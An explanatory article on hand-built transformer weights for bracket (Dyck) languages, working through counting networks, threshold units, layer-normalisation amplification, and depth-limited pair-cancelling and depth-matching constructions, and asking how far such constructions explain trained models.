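# Hand-built transformers for bracket languages and what they reveal about trained ones

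## Bracket languages, transformers, and what a hand-built network can show

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It turns a sequence of symbols into lists of numbers and passes those lists through a series of layers. Each layer scales and combines its inputs using numbers called weights, which determine what the network computes. The weights normally come from training, in which an algorithm starts from random values and adjusts them little by little, following the gradient of an error measure over many examples. But for a simple enough task, a person can choose every weight on paper, and the resulting network runs like any other. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects techniques for doing this, from adding two numbers to fetching a symbol from a given position. It presents the results as proofs of what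 transformers can compute and as idealised circuits to guide the analysis of trained models.

Using a hand-built network as a guide to trained ones takes more justification than using it in a proof. Hand-written weights that solve a task perfectly may show what training will find, if the task has one natural solution and gradient descent tends towards it. But the task might have a great many solutions, and training might never come near the hand-built one. Much of the research on this question uses a single family of tasks, which involve matching brackets.

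### Brackets, depth and the stack

A formal language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet, defined without reference to meaning. The Dyck languages, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, are the sets of correctly nested bracket strings. Dyck-k has k types of bracket, so "()(())" belongs to Dyck-1 and "([])" to Dyck-2. The string "([)]" does not belong to Dyck-2 because its pairs cross, even though every bracket has a partner. A short grammar generates Dyck-k. Each string is either empty or consists of an opening bracket, a Dyck-k string, the closing bracket of the same type, and another Dyck-k string.

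The depth at a position is the number of brackets opened and not yet closed:

depth(i) = (opening brackets up to position i) − (closing brackets up to position i)

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses the example "([{}])", where the depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Dyck-(k, D) contains only the strings of Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds D.

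The textbook way to check such a string uses a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. A program reads the string from left to right and puts each opening bracket on top of the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the top item and checks that the two brackets have the same type. The string is correct if every check succeeds and the stack ends up empty.

| Symbols read | Depth in "([])" | Stack | Depth in "([)]" | Stack |
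|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ( | 1 | ( |
| 2 | 2 | ( [ | 2 | ( [ |
| 3 | 1 | ( | 1 | error: ")" meets "[" |
| 4 | 0 | empty | 0 | – |

The two depth columns are identical, so depth alone cannot separate the correct string from the wrong one. Depth is enough when there is only one bracket type, because all the items on the stack are then the same and a counter can replace the stack. The program adds 1 for "(" and subtracts 1 for ")", and accepts the string if the count never falls below zero and finishes at zero. Both tests are necessary because a string like "())(()" finishes at zero but falls to −1 on the third symbol.

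Counting still fails with a separate counter for each bracket type. The string "([)]" is badly nested, but its round brackets alone read "()" and its square ones "[]", so it passes both counts. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists the strings that pass this weaker test as a separate language, Shuffle-Dyck. The counters do not record the order in which the brackets opened, so they cannot identify the last unclosed bracket. That bracket is the item on top of the stack (many papers call it the stack top), and it determines the only closing bracket that may come next.

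A depth limit also makes the number of possible stacks finite, so a machine with a fixed amount of memory can track the stack. With k = 2 bracket types and at most D = 3 open brackets, there are 15 possible stacks. For Dyck-(20, 10), on which Sharma and colleagues trained their models, there are about ten trillion, too many for a small network to store a separate response to each one.

### Why researchers chose brackets

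Program code is full of this kind of nesting, and ordinary sentences contain some of it. In "The keys that the guard carries are heavy", the verb "carries" agrees with "guard", the more recent noun, before "are" agrees with "keys". Grammars like the one above generate the context-free languages, which include arithmetic expressions and much of the syntax of programming languages. A 1959 theorem of Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger shows that every context-free language can be produced from some Dyck language by discarding the strings that fail a test a finite-memory machine can carry out, then replacing each bracket in the remaining strings with a fixed piece of text.

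In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021), Yao, Peng and colleagues argued that the depth-limited version is the better model of human language, because people rarely nest clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) also treats a depth limit of three as enough for the clause structure of European languages.

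Bracket languages are also practical for studying trained networks because a few lines of code can compute the depth and the last unclosed bracket at each position. Researchers can then compare what they find inside a model with the true values, which they cannot do for most of what a language model computes about English. But the task is narrow. Sharma and colleagues point out that success depends on retrieving a single matching symbol, which may favour networks that concentrate their attention on one place over networks that combine information from many.

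### One transformer layer

A transformer first gives each symbol a vector, its embedding, and adds another vector that depends on the symbol's position, the positional encoding. Write z_i for the sum at position i. Leaving out normalisation for the moment, a layer then computes:

```
q_i  = W_Q z_i      k_i = W_K z_i      v_i = W_V z_i
s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d      if j ≤ i,   otherwise −∞
a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)
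c_i  = z_i + Σ_j a_ij v_j
z'_i = c_i + W_2 max(0, W_1 c_i + b_1) + b_2
```

The matrices W and the vectors b are the weights, and d is the length of the query vectors. From each z_i the layer computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The dot product of q_i and k_j gives a score for each pair of positions, and the softmax in the third line turns the scores for each i into positive numbers that add up to 1. The table of these numbers is the attention pattern. For each position i, the layer multiplies every value v_j by the corresponding number and adds the results, so the queries and keys determine how much of each value reaches position i.

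The −∞ in the second line is the causal mask. It gives every later position a weight of exactly zero, so the fifth position can use only the first five symbols. A model that generates text one symbol at a time has to work this way, since the later symbols do not exist yet.

The last line is the MLP, a small feed-forward network that the layer applies to each position separately. It can test whether a number is negative or combine yes-or-no values with logical operations. The terms "z_i +" and "c_i +" are the residual connection, which adds each step's result to the vector and leaves the old contents in place. People who write weights by hand rely on this heavily, reserving separate coordinates for separate intermediate results. Yang and colleagues compare the outcome to a simple program in which each line sets a new variable and can use all the earlier ones. A layer may also contain several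 attention heads, each with its own W_Q, W_K and W_V, and it sums their outputs.

Layer normalisation, which the formula leaves out, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The original transformer applied it after each addition, but most current models apply it to the inputs of the attention step and the MLP. Normalisation often complicates building a network by hand because it rescales numbers the builder has chosen carefully. Some constructions omit it, and a few make use of the rescaling. Others store each number alongside its negative, which keeps the mean at zero, so normalisation can change only the overall scale if the learned shift is set to zero.

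Positional encodings give a transformer information about order, which attention alone lacks. Without them or a mask, shuffling the input would only shuffle the output. The original transformer used sines and cosines of different frequencies. Hand-built constructions often use something simpler, such as the single number i/n at position i of a string of length n.

### Uniform, softmax and hard attention

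If W_Q and W_K are zero, every attention score is zero, and softmax gives each of the i visible positions the weight 1/i. This is called uniform attention. Averaging over the visible symbols this way gives each symbol's count divided by i, so uniform attention is a natural way to count brackets.

Finding one particular bracket calls for hard attention, the opposite extreme from uniform attention, in which a position puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. Hahn considered both hard attention and ordinary soft attention in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). Definitions of hard attention differ over ties. Under unique-hard attention, the leftmost or rightmost tied position gets all the weight, while under average-hard attention, the tied positions share it equally. Only average-hard attention reproduces uniform attention when all positions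 tie.

Real models use softmax, which can approximate hard attention but never match it exactly. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) notes that a softmax weight cannot be exactly 0 without masking, or exactly 1 when more than one position is visible. The approximation gets worse as the string gets longer. If one position scores 10 and a thousand others score 0, the high-scoring position gets about 96% of the weight; with ten thousand others, it gets about 69%. A construction that relies on hard attention therefore has to be adjusted to work as an ordinary transformer on long inputs. The builder can widen the gap between scores as the maximum length grows, or rely on limited numerical precision to round the tiny weights down to zero. Theorems can seem to contradict each other because they assume different kinds of attention.

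### Recognising a string and predicting the next symbol

A transformer can act as a recogniser or a predictor for a bracket language. A recogniser reads a complete string and classifies it as in or out of the language, usually from the vector at the last position. A predictor gives a probability for every possible next symbol after each prefix. Language models are predictors, and most bracket experiments train their networks this way. Yao and colleagues link prediction to membership by saying that a model generates a language if, for some fixed threshold ε > 0, the language consists of exactly those strings in which every symbol has probability at least ε given the symbols before it.

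Recognisers and predictors must track somewhat different information. A recogniser must handle malformed strings, so if there is an error at, say, position 3, it must retain that information until the end of the string. A predictor trained on correct strings has no such errors to track. It needs the current depth to determine whether the string may end or another bracket may open, and the type of the last unclosed bracket to determine which closing bracket is legal.

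Even a perfect predictor cannot always predict the next bracket, because the data generator picks opening brackets at random. A common method makes opening a new bracket and closing the current one equally likely at intermediate depths. With eight bracket types, each opening bracket then has a probability of 1/16, and the one legal closing bracket has a probability of 1/2. For this reason, experimenters usually score their models on closing brackets. Sharma and colleagues count only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners, where a model cannot rely on the last few symbols alone.

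### Existence, accuracy and mechanism

There are three separate claims about how a hand-built network relates to a trained one. The weakest is that some setting of the weights solves the task. A stronger claim is that gradient descent from random weights produces a network as accurate as the hand-built one. The strongest is that the trained network gets its answers by the same internal steps.

A hand-built transformer shows that some setting of the weights solves a task, but not that training will find it. Strobl and colleagues describe expressivity (what some setting of the weights can compute) as a prerequisite for trainability. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives a simple example. In its artificial language, SpamLang, every sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated to the end, so after the first symbol the model only has to copy. Hand-chosen weights can do this for a vocabulary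 of any size, even with vectors of just two coordinates. Yet in training runs with vectors of 576 coordinates, learning became harder as the vocabulary grew. The paper attributes this to the output layer, which passes too little of the error signal back to the rest of the network.

Experiments can test whether two networks are equally accurate, but the result depends on the test strings. A network may score well on strings of the lengths it trained on by using a method that fails on longer ones. A stricter test is length generalisation, which is accuracy on strings longer than any in training. Yao and colleagues, who treated "existence" and "learned" as separate matters, trained on Dyck-(8, 10) strings of up to 700 symbols and tested on strings of 701 to 1,400. Good results on the longer strings rule out some of the methods a network might be using, but usually leave more than one possible.

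Different mechanisms can give the same answers on bracket languages, so accuracy cannot establish which one a model uses. Yao and colleagues built two different networks, one that cancels matched pairs from the inside outwards and a two-layer one that computes depth and then uses it to find the last unclosed bracket. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to at least 97% accuracy and found that their attention patterns typically did not match the depth-matching design, whereas the models that Sharma and colleagues trained did depend on attention to the last unclosed bracket. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* still called relating formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge. Identifying the mechanism in a particular model requires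 evidence from inside the network. For instance, researchers can block one part of the computation and check whether the model fails on the same inputs as the construction does with that part blocked.

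## Writing the weights for one bracket type, step by step

Dyck-1 is the easiest bracket language to write weights for, because one running count is enough to check a string. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) showed that uniform attention can keep such a count, and Yang and colleagues develop the idea into a complete two-layer network. The network uses four-dimensional vectors and needs a causal mask, but no positional encoding or layer normalisation.

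### The layout and the matrices

The builder starts by deciding what each coordinate will hold.

| Coordinate | Name | Value at position i | Step that writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o | +1 for "(", −1 for ")" | embedding |
| 2 | m | average of o over positions 1 to i | first-layer attention |
| 3 | e | max(0, −m) | first-layer MLP |
| 4 | t | average of e over positions 1 to i | second-layer attention |

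The embedding turns "(" into (1, 0, 0, 0) and ")" into (−1, 0, 0, 0). Each later step fills one coordinate that still holds zero, and the residual connection preserves the other three. The weights are:

```
FIRST LAYER
attention:  W_Q = W_K = 0         MLP:  W_1 = [ 0  −1  0  0 ]    b_1 = 0

            [ 0 0 0 0 ]                 [ 0 ]
      W_V = [ 1 0 0 0 ]           W_2 = [ 0 ]                    b_2 = 0
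            [ 0 0 0 0 ]                 [ 1 ]
            [ 0 0 0 0 ]                 [ 0 ]

SECOND LAYER
attention:  W_Q = W_K = 0         MLP:  all zeros

            [ 0 0 0 0 ]
      W_V = [ 0 0 0 0 ]
            [ 0 0 0 0 ]
            [ 0 0 1 0 ]
```

Zero queries and keys make the attention uniform. The single 1 in the first W_V copies o into the second coordinate of the value vector, so the attention step delivers

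m_i = (o_1 + … + o_i) / i = depth(i) / i.

The division by i is unavoidable because attention averages values instead of adding them. It does no harm at this step, since dividing by a positive number changes neither the sign of the depth nor whether it equals zero, and membership in Dyck-1 depends only on these two properties.

The first MLP has one hidden unit. Its input weights pick out m and flip its sign, and the ReLU function, max(0, x), keeps the result only if it is positive. So e is positive wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and zero elsewhere. The second layer then averages e as the first averaged o. Only six numbers in the network are nonzero: two in the embedding, one in each W_V, and one each in W_1 and W_2.

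### Two strings worked by hand

For the correct string "(()())" the network computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
| depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| m = depth/i | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average ends at zero and no position reports an error. The string "())(" also has two brackets of each kind, in a bad order:

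| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| m = depth/i | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 |

Here m also ends at zero, so a network that used only the final average would wrongly accept the string. But the depth falls to −1 at position 3, where e becomes 1/3. The second layer averages e over all four positions, and since e is zero at the other three, the result at the last position is 1/12.

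A pair of longer strings shows why a single layer of this design is not enough. After the first layer, the last positions of the incorrect string "())(()" and the correct string "()()()" both hold the vector (−1, 0, 0, 0), so no MLP working on that position alone can tell them apart. The second layer's attention separates them, giving t = 1/18 for the incorrect string and t = 0 for the correct one.

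The ReLU step has to come before this second averaging. If the second layer averaged m itself, positive values would cancel negative ones. In "())(" the average of m over the four positions is 1/6, which looks like the result for a valid string. The MLP prevents this cancellation by setting positive values to zero first.

These steps build a recogniser. A predictor trained on correct strings needs only the first layer, because a closing bracket is legal when m is positive and the string may end when m is zero.

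### From two numbers to a verdict

A string of length n belongs to Dyck-1 exactly when m_n and t_n are both zero. Wang, Wang and Kang (2026), in *An Algebra of Transformers*, restate the network in a formal algebra and explain why. The average m_n is zero only if opening and closing brackets are equally common. Since e is never negative, its average t_n is zero only if every e is zero, which means that the depth never fell below zero. The paper leaves the comparison with (0, 0) outside the network, which outputs only the two numbers. The paper also accepts the empty string by convention, because that string has no last position to inspect.

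That version has the same weights for strings of every length. Getting the network to output 1 or 0 by itself is harder. An MLP made of ReLU units computes a continuous function with straight pieces, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1. It can climb steeply, though, and Yang and colleagues give the standard units for this:

```
above_ε(x) = [ max(0, x) − max(0, x − ε) ] / ε
             0 when x ≤ 0,   1 when x ≥ ε

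zero_ε(x)  = [ max(0, x + ε) − 2 max(0, x) + max(0, x − ε) ] / ε
             1 when x = 0,   0 when x ≤ −ε or x ≥ ε
```

As weights, the first of these is a two-unit MLP:

```
        [ 1 ]            [  0 ]
W_1  =  [ 1 ]     b_1 =  [ −ε ]     W_2 = [ 1/ε  −1/ε ]     b_2 = 0
```

On the slope between the two flat parts, the output is a fraction with no useful meaning, so the builder has to guarantee that no input lands there.

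Logic is easier, because values that are already 0 or 1 leave no awkward cases in between. "Not p" is 1 − p, and "p and q" is max(0, p + q − 1). Any other rule over m yes-or-no inputs fits into one MLP with 2^m hidden units. Each unit responds to one combination of inputs, and the output weights list the combinations that should give 1. For Dyck-1 the rule is "m_n is zero and t_n is not above zero", which simplifies to

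accept = max(0, zero(m_n) − above(t_n)).

The second layer's MLP, idle until now, can compute both tests in spare coordinates, and the MLP of a third layer can combine them.

The last step is to choose ε. If the final depth is not zero, m_n differs from zero by at least 1/n. A dip at position i makes e at least 1/i there. Averaging over the string divides that by n, so a non-zero t_n is at least 1/n². For strings of up to N symbols, Yang and colleagues therefore set the thresholds at 1/N for the balance and 1/N² for the errors. With N = 6, these are 1/6 and 1/36. The string "(()())" gives max(0, 1 − 0) = 1. For "())(", the error signal is 1/12, which is above 1/36, so the result is max(0, 1 − 1) = 0.

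### The error signal shrinks as strings grow

Those thresholds stop working on longer strings. For example, a string of "()" pairs followed by "())(()" has its only dip at position n − 3, so t_n = 1/(n(n − 3)). The network built for N = 6 should output 0 for every string of this form.

| Length n | t_n | Output of the network built for N = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/18 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/70 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1/9,700 | 0.996 |
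| 1,000 | 1/997,000 | 0.99996 |

At ten symbols the network gives no clear answer, and at a hundred it accepts a string it should reject.

Better-chosen weights would only postpone this. The last position of the bad string holds (−1, 0, 0, t_n), while a correct string of the same length made of "()" pairs ends with (−1, 0, 0, 0). As n grows, the two vectors become arbitrarily close. A continuous function gives nearly equal outputs for nearly equal inputs, so a fixed MLP cannot keep outputting 0 for one and 1 for the other. The exact test on paper of whether t_n is zero avoids this problem only because it is not continuous.

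One solution is to let the weights depend on the maximum length, N. The steepest weight is then 1/ε = N², which is a million for strings of up to 1,000 symbols and a trillion for strings of up to a million. This construction is legitimate, but it requires a different network for each maximum length.

### Rounding and precision

A builder can use rounding to make the threshold unit behave like a true jump. If a number format has no values between 0 and some smallest step, and ε equals that step, no input can land on the unit's slope. But the format has to be fine enough to hold the signal. With 16 binary places after the point, the smallest step is 1/65,536. If smaller values round down to zero, the late dip described above disappears at around 260 symbols, and the bad string looks correct from then on.

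Bhattamishra and colleagues calculate that their counting network can handle lengths exponential in the number of bits, so the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length. For transformers with hard attention, Yao and colleagues proved that any slower growth is not enough, even when brackets nest only two deep.

### Amplifying the signal with layer normalisation

Layer normalisation lets one set of weights work for every input length. When the entries of a vector are all similarly small, dividing them by their standard deviation scales them up to full size. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) builds its network around this rescaling.

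They put a start symbol in front of every string. Averages at position i now divide by i + 1, and the network can also compute the number 1/(i + 1) by giving the start symbol the value 1, every other symbol the value 0, and averaging. Suppose x is a whole number that the network wants to compare with zero. For the dip test, x is minus the depth. The network has no direct access to x, only to x/(i + 1), and its MLP computes

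g = min( 0.5/(i + 1), (x − 0.5)/(i + 1) ) − min( 0, x/(i + 1) ).

g equals +0.5/(i + 1) if x is 1 or more, and −0.5/(i + 1) if x is 0 or less. Since x counts brackets, it is always a whole number and never lands on the sloping part of the function between 0 and 1. The formula uses only quantities that the network already has, so the MLP's weights are the same at every position. As i grows, the gap between neighbouring counts and the width of the slope shrink at exactly the same rate.

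After this step the signal is still small. The MLP treats every other coordinate in the same way, so all the entries end up with the same magnitude, 0.5/(i + 1). Each entry sits next to its own negative, which keeps the mean at zero. The standard deviation is then also 0.5/(i + 1), and dividing by it turns every entry into +1 or −1. For "())(" the dip test goes as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
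|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −depth | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g | −1/4 | −1/6 | +1/8 | −1/10 |
| After normalisation | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The error at position 3 reaches full strength before the next layer averages the errors. At the last position, that average is 1/5 (one error among four brackets and a start symbol), and repeating the same steps turns it into a clear "no". Yang and Chiang also write the procedure as a seven-line program in C-RASP, a programming language in which counting is the only way to move information between positions.

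Because layer normalisation acts on the whole vector, the MLP cannot shrink one coordinate and leave the rest unchanged. The step replaces every stored count with +1 or −1, so the network must extract every yes-or-no answer it will need from a count before it normalises.

Software usually adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but Yang and colleagues set this constant to exactly zero for amplification. With the common default of 0.00001, an entry of 0.5/(i + 1) comes out at about 0.16 at position 1,000 and keeps falling after that, so amplification only delays the shrinking of the signal.

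### The 2020 construction

Bhattamishra and colleagues gave each bracket type two coordinates, encoding "(" as (+1, −1) and ")" as (−1, +1). Zero keys made the attention uniform, so position i received depth/i and its negative, and a ReLU step kept whichever was positive. For k types, they used 2k coordinates to get k independent counters. This construction recognises Shuffle-Dyck, which ignores how brackets of different types interleave, and Dyck-1 is the case k = 1. They did not write out the final accept-or-reject decision, remarking only that an additional layer could easily produce it.

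They also looked for the same calculation in trained models by training small transformers to predict which symbols could legally come next. In one that had learned Shuffle-Dyck with two types, the outputs of the attention step had a correlation of about 0.99 with depth divided by length. Its attention was uniform, and the values for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that transformers learn the Dyck-1 algorithm in practice, but the evidence is slightly weaker than that. The training strings were all correct, so the model had no errors to detect, and the match covers only the averaging step, not the full recogniser. A high correlation also doesn't show that the model's answers depend on this quantity. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) later went beyond correlation in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by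 Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovering bracket counting as a short program from trained transformers.

Bhattamishra and colleagues identified a limitation of counting by averages. In a string that begins with a run of opening brackets, the average is 1 at every position of the run, so "((" and "(((" produce identical vectors. This is harmless in Dyck-1, where another opening bracket is always allowed. But a network with only a causal mask cannot enforce a depth limit of two or more this way, because the vector is the same whether or not the run has reached the limit. Adding a start symbol with value 0 makes the averages differ: 2/3 for "((" and 3/4 for "(((".

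### Other standard parts

Counting treats all earlier positions alike. Many other constructions need to read from one particular position, and Yang and colleagues collect several ways of doing it. In one of them, the positional encoding supplies j and j², and a position that wants to read from position q uses the score

2qj − j² = q² − (q − j)².

The score 2qj − j² is highest at j = q. For q = 3, positions 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, so hard attention reads position 3 exactly. However, j² grows without limit. Giving each position its own coordinate avoids large numbers but takes N coordinates for strings of up to N symbols. Random vectors that are nearly perpendicular work almost as well, and the number of coordinates they need grows only like log N.

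Softmax also gives some attention to neighbouring positions. If the best score leads by at least 1, multiplying all scores by ln(8N) (about 9 for N = 1,000) keeps the total error within 1/4. A stored 0 is then read as at most 1/4 and a stored 1 as at least 3/4, and a threshold unit in the next MLP restores the exact value.

Fetching the previous symbol is the same operation with q = i − 1. A simpler method works if the mask also hides each position from itself. With i/n as the positional encoding and as the score, the highest-scoring visible position is always the one just before. Under the ordinary causal mask, the builder can mark positions alternately −1 and +1 and use two attention heads. One head reads the latest even position and the other the latest odd one, so for any position one of the two has found its predecessor. The MLP then picks the right result with a conditional:

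if p = 1 then x, else y  =  max(0, x + p − 1) + max(0, y − p),

which is exact when p is 0 or 1 and both x and y lie between 0 and 1.

Two smaller tricks work around limits of the architecture. The residual connection only adds, so to clear a coordinate holding x, the MLP has to output −x, which it can compute as max(0, −x) − max(0, x). A ReLU layer can multiply a stored number by a constant but not by another stored number, so for that builders use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that curves near zero. The expression √(π/2) · [GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y)] is close to xy when both numbers are small, with an error of at most (|x| + |y|)³/4.

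## Networks for several bracket types with limited nesting

Counters do not record the order in which brackets opened, so they cannot determine which closing bracket may come next when there are several types. After "([()" the only legal closing bracket is "]", and after "[(()" it is ")". Both prefixes contain the same four symbols and end with the same one, so a layer of uniform attention without positional encodings produces the same vector at the last position of each.

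Yao and colleagues built two networks that avoid this problem for strings of limited nesting depth. The recogniser works by cancelling matched pairs and needs D + 1 layers for a depth limit of D, while the generator works by matching depths and needs only two layers.

### Cancelling pairs from the inside outwards

Every non-empty, correctly nested string contains an opening bracket directly followed by its matching closing bracket. Deleting all such pairs leaves a correct string with one fewer level of nesting, so "([])[]" becomes "()" and then nothing. A correct string of depth D or less disappears within D rounds of deletion, and an incorrect string never disappears completely.

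A transformer cannot delete symbols, so this one marks them as matched and makes later layers skip them. A start marker and an end marker surround the string, and each position holds five items:

| Item | Content | Changes between layers? |
|---|---|---|
| t | bracket type, written in about log₂ k bits | no |
| o | 1 for an opening bracket or the start marker, 0 for a closing bracket or the end marker | no |
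| p | position divided by length, i/n | no |
| m | match bit, initially 0 | yes |
| e | error bit, initially 0 | yes |

The first D layers are identical, and each has three hard-attention heads. One head copies the position's own vector. The other two use these scores:

```
left head:     j/n − m_j          for positions j < i
right head:    1 − j/n − m_j      for positions j > i
```

Unmatched positions score at least 0 and matched ones score below 0, so both heads skip positions that earlier layers have matched. The left head picks the nearest unmatched position on the left, and the right head picks the nearest one on the right.

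The MLP now has three vectors to work with: the position's own and those of its two nearest unmatched neighbours. An opening bracket can only have its partner on the right and a closing bracket only on the left, so the rule is:

```
candidate = right neighbour if o_i = 1,  left neighbour if o_i = 0

if m_i = 0 and one of the two brackets opens and the other closes:
      same type        →   set m_i to 1
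      different types  →   set e_i to 1
otherwise change nothing
```

Two types are the same if all their bits agree. The whole rule combines yes-or-no values, which ReLU units can do exactly.

For "([])" with D = 2, the two markers bring the length to n = 6. The match bits develop like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | ( | [ | ] | ) | end |
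| m at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m after the first layer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| m after the second layer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For example, when the left head processes the closing bracket at position 5, its first-layer scores for positions 1 to 4 are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 and 4/6. It therefore reads the "]" at position 4, and nothing changes because that is also a closing bracket. In the second layer, the scores of the matched brackets at positions 3 and 4 drop by 1, so the four scores become 1/6, 2/6, −3/6 and −2/6. The head then reads the "(" at position 2, and the outer pair cancels.

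The last layer checks whether every bracket is correctly matched. Each position j has the attention score e_j + 1 − m_j and the value (e_j, m_j). A correctly matched bracket scores 0 and anything else scores at least 1, so hard attention selects a faulty bracket if there is one. The final position receives (0, 1) only if every bracket is matched without an error, and the MLP accepts only that pair. With "([)]", the first layer sets error bits at "[" and ")", so the last layer retrieves (1, 0) from one of them and rejects the string.

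Working through the example by hand shows two gaps in the published formulas. Yao and colleagues' rule for the error bit omits the condition m_i = 0, although their description of the three states (matched, unmatched, error) implies it. Without that condition, the "[" in "([])" would attend to ")" in the second layer, despite already being matched, and set an error bit in a correct string. The start and end markers are also still unmatched after the second layer, so the final check has to exclude them. Both gaps are easy to close. The construction could even do without the error bit, since neighbouring brackets of different types never cancel and the final check would find them unmatched.

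The right head reads later symbols, which an ordinary left-to-right language model cannot do. For prediction, Yao and colleagues append a special symbol to the prefix and use D layers to collect the prefix's depth and the type of its last unclosed bracket. But each new symbol can change the vectors at all earlier positions, so the network must reprocess the whole prefix for every prediction.

### A depth-two version and its algebraic verification

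Yang and colleagues write out the smallest case that needs more than one round, Dyck-(1, 2). They replace the match bit with an "active bit" a, which is 1 until the bracket is matched, and use no error bit. The first layer compares each bracket with its immediate neighbours. In "(())(()())" it cancels three pairs, which leaves "()()" for the second layer. A string belongs to the language if all its active bits end at 0. For k types and depth D, they number the types from 1 to k, give closing brackets negative numbers, and repeat the second step for a total of D rounds.

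The score they print for finding the nearest active bracket, j/n − (a_j − 1), has a sign error. It adds 1 to the scores of matched brackets, so hard attention would choose them over active ones. In "(())", the three brackets before the last would score 0.25, 1.5 and 1.75, and the head would read the third, which is already matched. Reversing the sign to j/n + (a_j − 1) gives 0.25, −0.5 and −0.25, so the head correctly reads the first.

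Wang and colleagues repeat this score in their algebraic verification of the same network, and their proof does not expose the error. Their algebra describes a transformer as named actions, such as averaging or adding, that run in sequence or in parallel. The theorem states that the network, viewed from outside, reads a string, outputs its final active bits and waits for the next string. To prove it, they replace every internal action with a "silent step" and then use the algebra's axioms to remove these steps.

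That replacement discards what each action computes, so the proof would work equally well with a wrong score. The claim that the output bits are correct rests on a separate, conventional argument, which defines the neighbours directly as the nearest active brackets and never uses the score. The algebra therefore confirms the order of the steps but not the weights that implement them. Running the network on "(())" would test the weights better.

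### Using depth to find the last unclosed bracket

The two-layer generator relies on the fact that, after any position, the last unclosed bracket is the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as that position. If this opening bracket had already closed, the depth would have dropped below its present value and a later opening bracket would have had to raise it again, so the later bracket would be the most recent one at this depth. And if any bracket opened after it were still open, the present depth would be higher.

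As in the network for one bracket type, uniform attention in the first layer produces depth(i)/i. That network used only the sign of this number, but here the second layer has to compare depths at different positions. In "([]", positions 1 and 3 both have depth 1, but the averages are 1 and 1/3. Removing the division would not be enough, because attention scores are products. A position at depth 2 would give a score of 6 to a bracket at depth 3 and only 4 to one at the correct depth.

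Yao and colleagues solve both problems by turning each depth into a direction:

```
θ(depth) = arctan( depth / (D + 2 − depth) )
u_i      = ( cos θ(depth(i)),  sin θ(depth(i)) )
```

The unit vector u_i points the same way as the pair (D + 2 − depth, depth). With D = 2, the directions are:

| Depth | Pair | Angle | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | 0° | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 18.4° | (0.949, 0.316) |
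| 2 | (2, 2) | 45° | (0.707, 0.707) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 71.6° | (0.316, 0.949) |

The MLP receives only the averaged depth, depth/i, and 1/i, which another attention head can supply. From these it computes the same pair divided by i. At position 1 of "([]" the pair is (3, 1), and at position 3 it is (1, 1/3). Layer normalisation rescales both to the same length, which removes the factor 1/i and makes them equal.

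This normalisation comes after the MLP's first matrix rather than in either of the usual places. The matrix sets all other coordinates to zero and stores a negative copy of each number to keep the mean at zero. The ReLU then removes the negative copies, and the residual connection preserves the bracket's type, openness and position.

Two of these unit vectors have a dot product of 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 otherwise. The difference shrinks as D grows, because more directions have to fit into the same quarter circle. For neighbouring depths, the sine of the angle between them is at least 1/(D + 2), so the dot product falls short of 1 by an amount of order 1/D². Yao and colleagues use the bound 1/(10D²) and choose the second layer's score to match:

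score(i, j) = 20D² (u_i · u_j) + j/n + 2o_j

A bracket at the wrong depth loses more than 2 points, and only opening brackets gain 2. The position term is at most 1, so it can only break ties between opening brackets at the correct depth, in favour of the most recent.

Suppose the network has read "([]", with D = 2 and a maximum length of n = 4. The example leaves out the start marker. At position 3, the scores are:

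| j | Symbol | Depth | 80 (u_3 · u_j) | j/n | 2o_j | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 80 | 0.25 | 2 | 82.25 |
| 2 | [ | 2 | 71.55 | 0.50 | 2 | 74.05 |
| 3 | ] | 1 | 80 | 0.75 | 0 | 80.75 |

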